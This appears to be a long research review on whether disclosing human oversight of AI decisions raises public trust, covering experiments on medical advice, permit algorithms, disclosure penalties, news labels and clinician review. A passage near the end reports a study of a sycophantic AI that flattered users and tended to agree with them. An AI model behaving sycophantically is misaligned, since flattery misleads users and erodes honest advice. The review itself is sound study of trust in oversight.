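Three patients might all tell a pollster that a doctor should check AI prescriptions. The first would trust the prescriptions more after learning that a doctor had checked them. The second distrusts the software too much to accept its prescriptions either way, but thinks a clinic should at least have them checked. The third had never thought about errors in the software until the pollster asked, and is now worried. All three gave the same answer, but a clinic that announced that a doctor reviews its AI prescriptions would reassure only the first patient.

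The wording of a question can also make people more likely to favour a safeguard. A question that gives "potential risks" as a reason for regulation reminds people of the risks just before they answer. Asking about decisions "without human supervision" may have a similar effect, because the phrase suggests that supervision is normal and that somebody has removed it. Answers to such questions partly measure how people react to the wording, although neither wording is dishonest and the Rutgers question on regulation mentioned innovation as well as risk.

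Agreeing also has no consequences for respondents, and some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. This tendency may vary by country. Stanford HAI reports that people in Japan were among the least likely to agree with a range of statements about AI, including statements about nervousness as well as trust and excitement. Yet in the 2025 news survey, people in Japan tended to be more positive about AI than people in Europe and the US. Ranking countries by trust in AI could therefore give quite different results depending on the source.

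Support for safeguards appears strong even among people who like AI or use it often, which suggests that it isn't simply a sign of distrust. Johns Hopkins found that even the people with the most favourable views of AI wanted a right to a human. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Republicans who were confident that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% to 56%, while among Democrats it fell from 56% to 44%. Yet 57% of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, close to the 62% of Democrats who did. At least 13% of Republicans must therefore have been both confident in AI and in favour of regulating it strictly. Regulation may be a reason for their confidence, or they may just see it as a sensible precaution with a technology they already like.

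People also use a lot of AI that nobody checks for them. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, a survey of 2,093 adults in March 2026, found that one in seven people in the UK have used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service, mostly out of convenience and curiosity. Across the nine countries in the 2026 news survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted its answers, as did 76% of those who used it for advice. Simon notes that trust was not the main reason people used AI, as 64% chose faster and easier answers, while only 21% said that it gave them more reliable information than other sources.

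People may want human oversight most where they cannot check or refuse the AI's decision themselves, however reliable they think the AI is. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask again or see a doctor. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no such choice, and may not know that software was involved.

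## Does a human in the loop raise trust in AI decisions?

Telling people that a human takes part in an AI decision raises their trust in some experiments and makes no measurable difference in others. In experiments that also varied the AI's accuracy, people cared about accuracy at least as much as about the human. Other studies compare AI with a human working without it, so they measure how much less people trust AI than a human, but not how much adding a human reviewer would raise trust.

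### Medical advice and care

Naomi Aoki's *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* (2021) reports an online experiment in Japan about AI-aided nursing care plans. According to Reis, Reis and Kunde's *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), people who were assured that humans would remain the decision-makers trusted the combination of human and AI more than people who were not. The difference was statistically significant, meaning it was unlikely to be due to chance, but not necessarily large. Both groups were told about a human and an AI working together, so the experiment shows that saying clearly who decides can help, but not that people trust a human and an AI together more than an AI alone.

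Reis and colleagues ran two experiments that did make that comparison. Participants read short exchanges in which a patient used a digital health platform to ask about giving up smoking, having a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux, and received an answer. One group believed that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that an AI and a physician had written them together. Everyone read the same answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited and checked, so any difference in the ratings must have come from the label.

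The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities, with 350 in each group. On a seven-point scale, they rated the physician's answers as more reliable than the AI's by a modest 0.28 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a random person from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

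Adding a physician to the AI did not significantly change people's ratings. They rated the physician working alone 0.29 standard deviations above the AI and physician together, almost exactly the same margin as over the AI alone. The results for empathy were similar (0.27 over the AI and 0.26 over the combination), and the label did not affect how easy people found the answers to understand. The study therefore shows that people preferred a physician working alone, but not that they want a physician to check AI advice. With 350 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation from adding a physician, but probably not a large one.

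The second experiment makes it unlikely that people overlooking the physician explains the result. Reis and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, and at the end they asked participants where the advice had come from. They excluded the 137 who answered wrongly and found the same pattern among the remaining 1,230. Participants were also at least 0.31 standard deviations less willing to follow advice that an AI had helped to produce, whether or not a physician was involved.

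At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Those shown the combined version were told that a licensed doctor reviewed every response and could revise or add to it. In that group, 22.9% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of the AI group and 19.3% of the physician group. These differences could easily be due to chance. Saving a link also takes little commitment, and people might do it out of curiosity about a service whose advice they would not follow.

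Reis and colleagues suggest that wording may explain why their result differs from Aoki's. Aoki clearly told participants that humans made the decision. Reis and colleagues' participants read about a chatbot whose answers a doctor had "revised and supplemented", which could mean a careful rewrite or a few corrected words. But the studies also differed in country, kind of care, and whether the comparison group had heard about a human. An experiment that used both wordings on the same decision could test this explanation.

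Ana Bracic and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, a conjoint experiment with 3,000 US adults. In December 2024, each participant evaluated 12 imaginary medical visits, shown in pairs. The visits varied in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved the AI and what data its developers had used, according to Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now?*. Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present.

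Participants were also more likely to choose a visit when the AI was described as performing better. Compared with the baseline description, the chance of a visit being chosen rose by 19 points when the AI was said to perform as well as a general practitioner, 25 points when it matched a specialist, and 33 points when it outperformed specialists. A clinician had about as much effect as an AI that matched a general practitioner, and a little over half as much as one that outperformed specialists.

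Bracic and colleagues measured trust as well as choice, and the results for the two were mostly similar. The exception was an AI as good as a general practitioner, which raised trust more than a clinician did but had almost the same effect on choice. Patients may choose a visit with a clinician for reasons other than trust, such as wanting someone to examine them, answer their questions or keep them company while they hear bad news.

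This may also explain why the effect was so much larger than in the experiments on written advice. Removing the clinician from a medical visit takes away a person the patient would have met, whereas patients never meet the doctor who revises a chatbot's answers. A hospital that replaced its doctors' appointments with AI and had a doctor read the transcripts should not count on the full 18 points. Wadley reports a warning from Nicholson Price, who co-authored both this study and the article on the reasons for putting humans in the loop, that clinicians may not always be available or have the time or skill to oversee AI at each visit.

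### Visas and parking permits

Early debate about algorithms in government focused on tools that help judges with bail and sentencing, but officials now use similar tools for many other decisions, as *Fair governance with humans and machines* (2024) notes. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, studied a more routine decision, processing permit applications. They ran a conjoint experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019, almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

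Each participant saw five pairs of systems for deciding on work visas and chose one system from each pair, then did the same for residents' parking permits. For half of the participants, parking permits depended on where the applicant lived, and officials had little discretion. For the other half, permits depended on the applicant's needs and caring responsibilities, and officials had a lot of discretion. The systems differed in how much of the decision an algorithm made, how accurate the algorithm was, what it cost, whether applicants could appeal and whether they could find out how it worked. They also differed in a feature specific to each kind of permit, such as whether a private company had developed the algorithm.

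The table shows how many percentage points each change raised or lowered the chance that participants would choose a system. Most standard errors are about one point.

| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
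| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost per application rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants can no longer appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm is no longer available | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Horvath and colleagues conclude that people preferred more human involvement for visas and for parking permits with little discretion, but preferred to limit it to 25% for parking permits with wide discretion. The evidence for this pattern is weak. Of the nine effects of human involvement, only the 4-point gain for visas meets the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. Three more meet a looser 10% standard, including the gain from 25% human involvement for parking permits with wide discretion. All nine effects were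 small. For visas, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% mattered twice as much as giving officials three-quarters of the decision.

The descriptions probably made human involvement seem less important than it would in real life. In every version "an administrator processes the application", even when the algorithm made 100% of the decision, so participants could picture an official in all of the systems. It is also unclear what it means for an official to make 25% of a decision. The official might decide a quarter of the cases, contribute a quarter of an applicant's score, or have a veto that they seldom use. Only the veto closely resembles the oversight of a doctor who must approve each of an AI's prescriptions.

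The possibility of appeal mattered more than twice as much as the largest human share. Both are checks on the algorithm, but an applicant can start an appeal when a decision seems wrong, while an official who takes part in every decision may agree with the algorithm's mistake. If people want oversight partly so that they can contest a decision, telling them they can appeal may reassure them more than telling them staff are involved. The experiment did not specify whether a human would hear the appeal, though many participants presumably assumed so.

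Horvath and colleagues also tested whether people want human involvement more when an algorithm is less accurate. That would make sense if people value officials mainly for catching errors. An official who catches half of an algorithm's mistakes prevents 10 wrong decisions per 100 applications if the algorithm is right 80% of the time, but only 0.5 per 100 if it is right 99% of the time. The official prevents 20 times as many errors with the worse algorithm, so better accuracy should matter less to people when officials make most of the decision.

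There was little sign of this. When officials made 75% of the decision rather than none of it, the value of a more accurate algorithm changed by between −2 and +5 points, depending on the task and the level of accuracy, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Participants may not have expected officials to catch errors, or they may have misunderstood the accuracy figure. A sample screen described the algorithm's accuracy as "99% of decisions are correct", which participants could have read as the accuracy of decisions after officials had corrected any errors.

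Human involvement did make people more accepting of a higher cost in one case. For parking permit decisions that involved little discretion, a cost of £100 reduced support for a system by 7 points less when officials made most of the decision. Participants may have thought it reasonable for a service with more staff to cost more. Horvath and colleagues also asked participants to rate how fair each system was, and human involvement affected these ratings even less than it affected choices. Its largest estimated effect on fairness ratings was 0.02, compared with 0.11 for raising the accuracy of a visa algorithm from 80% to 99%.

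### Humans compared with AI

*Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) describes an online experiment with 2,100 people in Hungary, who rated their trust in hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. Participants were randomly assigned to rate either decisions that involved humans or decisions supported by AI. Across the four areas, the average rating was 5.1 for decisions involving humans and about half a point lower for those supported by AI. The exception was investment, where participants did not trust decisions involving humans more.

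Orbán and Stefkovics's study is best read as a comparison of humans with AI, so it cannot show whether adding a human reviewer would raise trust. The phrase "human involvement" could mean that the first group read about an AI with a human reviewer, but the study also calls what they rated "human-based decisions" and describes the other group's decisions as "supported by AI". That last phrase could mean that a human was involved in the AI group's decisions too, and those decisions still got lower ratings.

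*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* examines the reverse case, in which AI is added to a human's work. Its 1,276 participants read about a physician who used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or about one whose description did not mention AI. They rated the physician who used AI at 3.61 to 3.66 for trustworthiness, depending on the use, and the other physician at 3.88. They also considered the physician who used AI less competent and less empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment with that physician.

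Even a physician who used AI only for administration got lower ratings, and the differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. A fear of wrong diagnoses does not easily explain this. Participants may have taken any mention of AI as a sign of an impersonal practice or a doctor who cuts corners. But they were rating the physician, not the AI or a particular diagnosis, so a clinic that presents a trusted doctor as its AI's overseer could make the public trust that doctor somewhat less.

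### Naming the reviewers

People who trust a human reviewer might trust a named kind of expert more. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ties of Trust* with 29 people in Thessaloniki, Greece. The participants used a tool in which ChatGPT analysed politicians' pre-election speeches, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they believed its charts were accurate.

All participants first saw a chart they knew ChatGPT had made, then a second chart. The control group was told that ChatGPT had also made the second chart, using a different approach. The experimental group was told that ChatGPT had made it and humans had validated it. Finally, both groups saw the second chart again and were told that data journalists had validated it.

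| Chart and description | Control group (14 people) | Experimental group (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First chart, by ChatGPT | 2.86 | 2.93 |
| Second chart, by ChatGPT (control) or by ChatGPT with human validation (experimental) | 3.50 | 3.93 |
| Second chart again, validated by data journalists | 3.86 | 3.93 |

The experimental group's rating rose by one point when they heard about human validation, but the control group's rating rose by 0.64 without any mention of humans, perhaps because the second chart was more convincing or because people expected a second attempt to be better. That leaves about 0.36 points that could be due to human validation, and with so few participants, the uncertainty ranges for the two groups' ratings of the second chart overlap. Paraschou and colleagues conclude that trust rises significantly with a human in the loop, but the comparison with the control group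 is much weaker evidence for this than the one-point rise suggests.

Learning that the validators were data journalists did not raise the rating further among people who already knew that humans had checked the chart. In the control group, which had not been told about any validation, it raised the rating by 0.36. This fits the idea that people care more that someone checked than what that person's job is. But journalists were an unfortunate choice for political speeches, because interview participants worried that they might be politically biased. Participants considered political scientists well suited to the work and expressed no concern about their objectivity. One participant thought that machines could judge such material more objectively than people. A different profession might have raised the ratings further, but the experiment did not test one.

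The participants were also far from typical. About three-quarters were university students, all had some background in science or technology, and the researchers recruited them through personal and academic networks. They could also inspect the speeches behind these charts, so they had less need to rely on a reviewer than most patients or visa applicants do.

### When does a human matter more?

These experiments offer little support for the idea that people want a human more when the stakes are higher. A 75% human share added 4 points for work visas and 3 for parking permits with little discretion, though a visa is more likely to change someone's life. The comparison is not ideal, because the UK participants would not be applying for those visas themselves, while many of them might need to park. In Hungary, investment was the only area in which participants did not trust decisions involving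 humans more, even though a bad investment could cost people their savings.

The type of task seems to matter more than the stakes. People may see investment as calculation, which computers do well, and diagnosis or hiring as requiring someone to understand a particular person. They may also have doubts about the people who work in finance. Among the Hungarian participants who rated human-based decisions, people in their sixties trusted medical decisions 0.9 points more than people under 30 did, but trusted investment decisions 0.4 points less, after controlling for other characteristics. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 841 participants chose between algorithms and human decision-makers in finance and romance. It also found that the type of task affects how people weigh keeping control against getting a better outcome.

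Trust in AI also depends on what people have recently been thinking about human decision-makers. University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey experiment on discrimination in public-sector hiring, with 11,000 people in eight European countries. People who first thought about the limitations of human decision-making then saw AI more favourably, while those who considered AI first became more critical of human decision-makers. The experiment did not test human review of AI decisions, but it suggests that a human in the loop would be less reassuring where people already suspect officials of bias. For example, an employer that has just lost a discrimination case might gain little trust by promising that its managers will review the software's choices.

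A similar suspicion could explain the result for parking permits that depended on need. Officials with wide discretion can take account of a sick relative, but they can also favour people they like. An applicant might therefore want an official to have a small part in the decision but not a large one. Horvath and colleagues suggest that future research compare the preferences of applicants who could show such a need with those of applicants who could not. The preference for a 25% share was also statistically weak, so it may have been due to chance.

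A reviewer who cannot overrule the AI cannot prevent a mistake, so having that power ought to matter a great deal. Aoki's finding suggests that it does. But the physician in Reis and colleagues' experiments could also change the AI's answers, and people rated the advice no better for it. The results may differ because humans made the decision with help from AI in Aoki's study, while in Reis and colleagues' experiments an AI wrote the answer and a physician corrected it. Similarly, in the news surveys, many more people were comfortable with a journalist helped by AI than with an AI that had some human oversight.

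To test this properly, researchers would have to change only the human's role. One group might read that a doctor may look at the AI's advice, another that a doctor must approve it, and a third that a doctor decides after seeing it. If trust were higher only in the third group, that would suggest people want a human decision-maker and do not see a reviewer as much of a substitute. It would help to tell every group how often the doctor changes the AI's advice, because people who read that the doctor decides may otherwise assume the doctor catches more errors.

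People's existing attitudes also affect how much human involvement raises their support for AI decisions. Horvath and colleagues asked participants beforehand whether they would rather use a smartphone app or deal with a person for tasks such as applying for a permit. Among people who preferred to deal with a person, support for visa systems rose from 47% with no human share in the decision to 54% with a 75% share. Among people who preferred apps, the human share made little difference to support. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for visas but not for parking permits. Knowledge of AI, which the researchers measured with a short quiz, did not significantly change how people responded to human involvement.

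In Hungary, by contrast, people with a good understanding of AI had a weaker preference for human decisions, as did people with few privacy concerns and people with an open personality. Orbán and Stefkovics did not assign these characteristics at random, so teaching people about AI might not have the same effect. People who understand AI well may have learned about it because they already liked it. The two studies also measured different things, since the Hungarian one compared humans with AI and the British one varied how large a role humans played in systems that all used AI.

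Hungarians who had more trust in their parliament, courts, police and political parties also had more trust in the decisions they read about, whether humans or AI made them. People who distrust the state may therefore be suspicious of both its AI and the officials who oversee it, in which case adding an official would do little to reassure them.

### How much of the gap does a human close?

Organisations that add a human to an AI may hope to be trusted as much as if they used no AI. To measure how close they come, researchers need trust ratings for an AI alone, an AI with a human, and a human alone. They can then divide the trust gained by adding a human to the AI by the gap between the human alone and the AI alone. A result of 0% would mean that adding the human did not raise trust, and 100% would mean that people trusted the AI with a human as much as a human alone.

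The experiments by Reis and colleagues had all three. In the first, adding a human closed about 4% of the gap in empathy and none of the gap in reliability, and neither figure can be distinguished from zero. The Reuters Institute's surveys allow a similar calculation for comfort with news. In 2026, adding some human oversight to an AI closed about 13% of the gap. In 2025, it closed 18%, while having a journalist do most of the work with some help from AI closed 62%.

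The other studies lack at least one of the three ratings. Bracic and colleagues found that people much preferred a visit with a clinician, but every visit in their experiment involved AI, so they had no ordinary appointment to compare it with. In the permit experiment, the human share of the decision never went above 75%, so there was no rating for a fully human decision. Aoki found that an assurance can raise trust in a human and an AI together, but we can't tell how much of the gap it closed without a rating for AI alone.

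A human overseer could also close much of the gap between trust in AI and trust in humans but make little practical difference if the gap is small. The Hungarian participants, for example, trusted an AI almost as much as a human for investment. Where the gap is wide, as with news, an overseer could raise comfort noticeably but still leave most people uncomfortable.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns a single decision or piece of advice, which a human could in principle check before it takes effect. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions on a long task, and a person who had to approve every one would lose much of the benefit of using the agent. People might then care less about whether a human is in the loop than about which actions need approval and whether anyone can undo the rest.

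## When does visible oversight fail to reassure, or lower trust?

Human oversight may fail to reassure people because they object to the use of AI so strongly that a reviewer makes little difference, or because they doubt that the reviewer would ever disagree with the AI. Hearing about a safeguard may also act as a warning, making them think of a danger they had not considered. Experiments give some support to the first two explanations but only indirect support to the third. In most of the experiments where trust fell, participants had also just learned that AI was involved, or had read about its risks.

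### Disclosing the AI and the reviewer together

When people admit to using AI, others tend to trust them less. *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Trust fell in every experiment. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

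Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wordings, but trust still fell. Some participants read that the person had used AI only for proofreading, and others read that a human had reviewed the AI's output.

The drop is measured against people who were told nothing about AI, so it does not show that human review fails to reassure people. Someone who reads that a human reviewed an AI's output learns both that AI was used and that somebody checked it. If learning about the AI lowers trust more than learning about the check raises it, trust falls overall even though the check helped. Ober does not report how much trust fell with the gentler wordings, so it is unclear whether mentioning the review made the drop any smaller.

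To separate the effect of human review from the effect of disclosing AI use, researchers need a third group that hears about the AI but not about the reviewer. Matveev and Matveeva (2026) included such a group in *Authorship Attribution and Trust in AI-Generated Scientific Texts*. They gave 183 Russian-speaking volunteers, mostly students, the same AI-written text about superconductors. One group saw no label, another saw a note at the end that the text was AI-generated, and a third saw a note that read "AI-generated, human-edited". Average trust on a seven-point scale was 5.6 with no label, 4.1 with the AI label and 5.4 with the human-edited label. The 0.2-point difference between the human-edited label and no label was not statistically significant, but the 1.3-point difference between the human-edited label and the AI label was a very large effect.

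The effect Matveev and Matveeva report may be too large to believe. Reis and colleagues used groups more than five times the size and found no gain when participants thought a physician had revised an AI's medical advice. Matveev and Matveeva's article also contains contradictory figures. In one set of results, people who saw the human-edited label did slightly better on a comprehension quiz than those who saw no label, and in another they did worse. The experiment still illustrates how a review statement could offset most of the trust lost by disclosing AI use, yet appear to have lowered trust when the text is compared with an unlabelled one.

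*Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacious arguments, compared trust in commenters under four authorship labels and with no label. Trust averaged 3.69 for a human, 3.39 for "Human+AI", 3.06 for "AI+Human", 2.93 for AI and 2.83 with no label. If readers take the order of the names to show who did most of the work, adding some human involvement to AI work closed about 17% of the gap between AI and human, while human work with some AI help closed 61%. The difference between "AI+Human" and AI alone could easily be due to chance. The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey on comfort with news produced almost the same percentages, 18% and 62%.

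People in this experiment trusted the unlabelled comments least, so disclosing AI did not lower trust there. Perhaps they suspected that the unlabelled comments came from an AI, or thought little of anonymous commenters. Either way, the loss of trust from disclosing AI that Schilke and Reimann found in all 13 of their experiments probably depends on what people assume when nobody mentions AI. For example, students assume that their professor grades their work, and may feel let down to learn otherwise.

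### Who loses the trust?

Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the professor, the firm or the designer, not in the AI or the reviewer. In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they examined why trust in such people and firms falls. In one experiment, 94 people imagined working for a warehouse company and read a letter in which its managing director dismissed a colleague. Half saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. One of the trust questions was whether they would be comfortable giving him a task critical to them even if they could not monitor him.

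Disclosing the use of ChatGPT also lowered participants' ratings of how typical the director's working practices were, how committed he was to his job and how authentic he was. Schilke and Reimann argue that people first notice that something is unusual, then ask whether the person is making an effort and being sincere. But they did not vary these impressions independently, so the order remains a theory.

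They also asked 130 people about an acquaintance, a human resources manager who had started using ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. Some worried about errors, but others complained that she was "taking the easy route" or would not see the real person behind an application. The questions prompted people to consider whether she was following common practice, doing her job properly and being sincere, so these themes were likely to come up.

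A reviewer can do little about some of these complaints. If an employee resents that the director did not bother to write a dismissal letter himself, learning that he read it before sending it will hardly help. Nobody in the warehouse experiment read about a review, so this is only a possible explanation of why mentioning one did not remove the penalty in the earlier experiments. But it suggests that human review can fail to reassure people who have no particular doubts about the AI's accuracy.

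Another result fits this explanation. In a passage quoted by Glessmer (2025) in *Currently readin Schilke & Reimann*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) write that a person who discloses AI use is "trusted even less than an autonomous AI agent performing the same task". People seem to blame the person for handing over work that he or she was supposed to do. If they were worried mainly about the AI's mistakes, they should trust the person more than the AI alone, because a person might catch some of them.

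It is therefore unclear whether the penalty would apply to a professional overseer. If patients knew from the start that an AI would write an acne app's prescriptions, the physician employed to check those prescriptions has not handed over any work they expected her to do. A family doctor who starts using AI is more like the professor. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that people think less of a doctor who uses AI, even if only for administrative work.

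A clinic that mentions neither the AI nor the reviewer takes a risk, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use of AI. They also found that people with a positive view of technology penalised disclosure slightly less, and they think the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common at work. They ran their experiments no later than May 2025, and the use of AI has grown a great deal since.

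### Reviewed news that loses subscribers

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long disclosures of AI use. Participants read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written, in three sessions of four articles each. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, one group saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph that listed what the AI had done, said that human editors had reviewed the article before publication, and gave an address for reporting errors.

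| | No disclosure | One line | Paragraph that mentions human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

People trusted lifestyle articles less, and were less willing to subscribe, when they read the version that mentioned human review. That version did not affect trust in political articles. Compared with no disclosure, the drop in willingness to subscribe was clearly significant only for articles that the AI had largely written.

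The study doesn't establish that the human editors caused this, because the paragraph also told readers that the AI was responsible for "initial story development, writing, and factual synthesis", which makes its role sound much larger than the single line does. Readers may have reacted to that, to the paragraph's length, or to the invitation to report errors. The study was also small. Prajod and colleagues excluded six of their 40 participants for not noticing a disclosure, which left 16 people who saw the single line and 18 who saw the paragraph. And since everyone read the articles without disclosures first, boredom or practice could explain some of the differences from that session.

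Even so, 22 of the 34 participants preferred the longer disclosure. Some felt that the single line left out important information, including the assurance that a human had approved the article. A publisher that asked its readers which version they wanted would probably choose the one that lost it subscribers. This is another reason not to use demand for oversight in opinion polls to predict how oversight will affect trust. But losing some trust is not necessarily bad for readers if the longer text gives them a more accurate idea of how much the AI wrote.

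Readers also checked sources more often when they had seen a disclosure. They did so for 31% of articles without one, 42% with the single line and 46% with the paragraph. Prajod and colleagues had planned to treat checking as a sign of low trust, but in interviews more people gave curiosity about the topic as a reason than gave trust, so the checking may simply reflect interest in the story.

### Doubts about the reviewer's independence

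Some people doubt that a human who has seen the AI's answer can still judge the case independently. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, tested this with two experiments in Germany. Participants imagined being the patient in four visits to an eye clinic, where a doctor examined images of their retina. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features of the images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed before choosing the final diagnosis and treatment.

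The 489 participants in the first experiment were employees studying part-time at a German university. When the AI suggested a diagnosis rather than only highlighting features, they trusted the medical decisions less (an average of 5.00 out of 7, compared with 5.37), considered the doctor or clinic less trustworthy (4.93 compared with 5.40), and felt more strongly that their individual circumstances had been neglected. They were about equally willing to follow the advice in both versions.

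In the second experiment, with 570 participants, Schaffernak and colleagues also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. When she looked at it together with the retinal images, people again trusted her decisions less if the AI had suggested a diagnosis. But when she formed her own opinion before looking at the AI's output, a suggested diagnosis made no significant difference to trust. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor, and indicated that they would trust a more independent doctor more.

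People therefore seem to care how a human checks an AI, not only whether one does. This is reasonable, because a doctor who makes her own diagnosis first gives the patient something close to a second opinion, while a doctor who starts from the AI's diagnosis may just agree with it. This could partly explain why Reis and colleagues found no benefit from a physician who had "revised and supplemented" an AI's answers, since that physician had to start from what the AI had written.

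These results show that patients can value a safeguard much less if the AI appears to influence the person who is supposed to check it. They are not evidence of a warning effect. A doctor made the final decision in every version, so the experiments cannot show what people would think of the AI without one. A clinic could have its doctors read the AI's suggestion later in their work and tell patients about the change, although this would take more of the doctors' time than reading it first.

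### Drawing attention to risk

To explain why an AI needs an overseer, an organisation has to mention what could go wrong. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, measured how people react to such risks. They showed 1,198 people in the UK three descriptions of government work, one each on taxes, welfare benefits and decisions about bail. Each description had one of five versions. In one version, officials did the work without AI. In another, AI did routine tasks and brought practical benefits. The other three versions described the same benefits and added a paragraph about a risk:

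- The government could come to depend on AI and lose the staff and skills to do without it.
- People might not be able to fully contest the AI's decisions.
- The AI's reasoning could be too opaque for anyone to assess.

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21, the level for officials working without AI, to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. Adding a paragraph about any one of the three risks brought trust below 3.21, so that paragraph must have lowered trust by more than half a point.

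People's sense of losing control changed even more. It averaged 4.14 out of 7 when officials did the work and rose by 0.36 when AI did it and was described as bringing benefits. When the description also included a risk, the average was between 5.36 and 5.43, depending on the risk. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI. Even the favourable description made people feel less in control, although it also made them trust the government more.

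Participants in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment read about risks but not safeguards. None read an announcement that an official checks every decision, which might bring the same risks to mind but would also describe a protection against them. The measure of trust was also very broad. Participants rated statements about whether the government always acts in citizens' best interests and makes quick and good decisions, so the results show little about how accurate they thought the AI was.

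The paragraph on contesting decisions lowered trust in the main experiment, but this result supports oversight more than it counts against it. In a pretest with 301 people, those who read the paragraph were less likely to believe that they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state. They had learned that a safeguard was missing. The drop in trust fits the experiment on visas and parking permits, in which the chance to appeal mattered more to people than having officials take part in every decision.

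A short warning has a much weaker effect than a paragraph about a risk. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a sycophantic AI, which tended to agree with users and flatter them. Participants saw no label, a label that only disclosed the use of AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or the same warning with a description of the impact sycophancy could have.

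The label that only disclosed the use of AI made no measurable difference. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered trust in the AI's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18. People were also slightly less likely to say they would return to it. But they relied on its advice almost as much as they did without the warnings.

A warning about sycophancy names a specific fault, which a statement about a reviewer normally does not. If naming a fault lowers trust in an AI's performance by only a tenth of a standard deviation, mentioning a reviewer would probably lower it by less, unless people infer a lot from the reviewer's presence. The comparison is rough, because someone chatting with an AI can judge its answers directly, while a patient told about a reviewer may have little else to judge by.

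The research on mobile phone radiation also suggests that any effect would be small. In small experiments by Wiedemann and Schütz, precautions made people feel somewhat more threatened. In a newer and much larger experiment by Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, simple advice did not make people more worried. The larger experiment deserves more weight, but it tested advice that people could follow themselves, while Wiedemann and Schütz tested measures that the authorities would take. Human oversight is more like those measures, so the newer result does not completely overturn the older one.

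### Asking people to check the AI themselves

Some systems make their users do the checking. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this that build on the same researchers' 2020 study. In the 2020 study, people who corrected an image-recognition system trusted it less than people who did not, and underestimated its accuracy.

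That result had at least two possible explanations. People might have lost trust because correcting errors made them pay more attention to errors, or because they expected the system to learn from their corrections and were disappointed. In the first of the new experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues separated these explanations. Some participants only marked whether the system had identified an object correctly, while others also adjusted the boxes it had drawn around objects. The researchers led some participants in each group to believe that the system was learning from their feedback.

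People who adjusted the boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. Whether people believed the system was learning made no significant difference, which counts against the disappointment explanation. All groups thought the system became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

The other two experiments used a system that identified the topic of a text. Participants gave feedback by adjusting a list of the words most relevant to the topic, and relevance is partly a matter of opinion. Giving this feedback did not lower trust or perceived accuracy. People in all groups thought the system was getting better, although its accuracy did not change in these experiments either.

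Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that the effect on trust depends on whether users are correcting objective errors or expressing their own judgement. This is plausible, but images and texts differ in other ways. For example, a misplaced box is easier to notice than a poorly chosen word in a list. If the conclusion is right, patients might lose some trust in an acne app that asked them to correct its outline of each spot, but might not lose trust in one that asked which side effects they most wanted to avoid.

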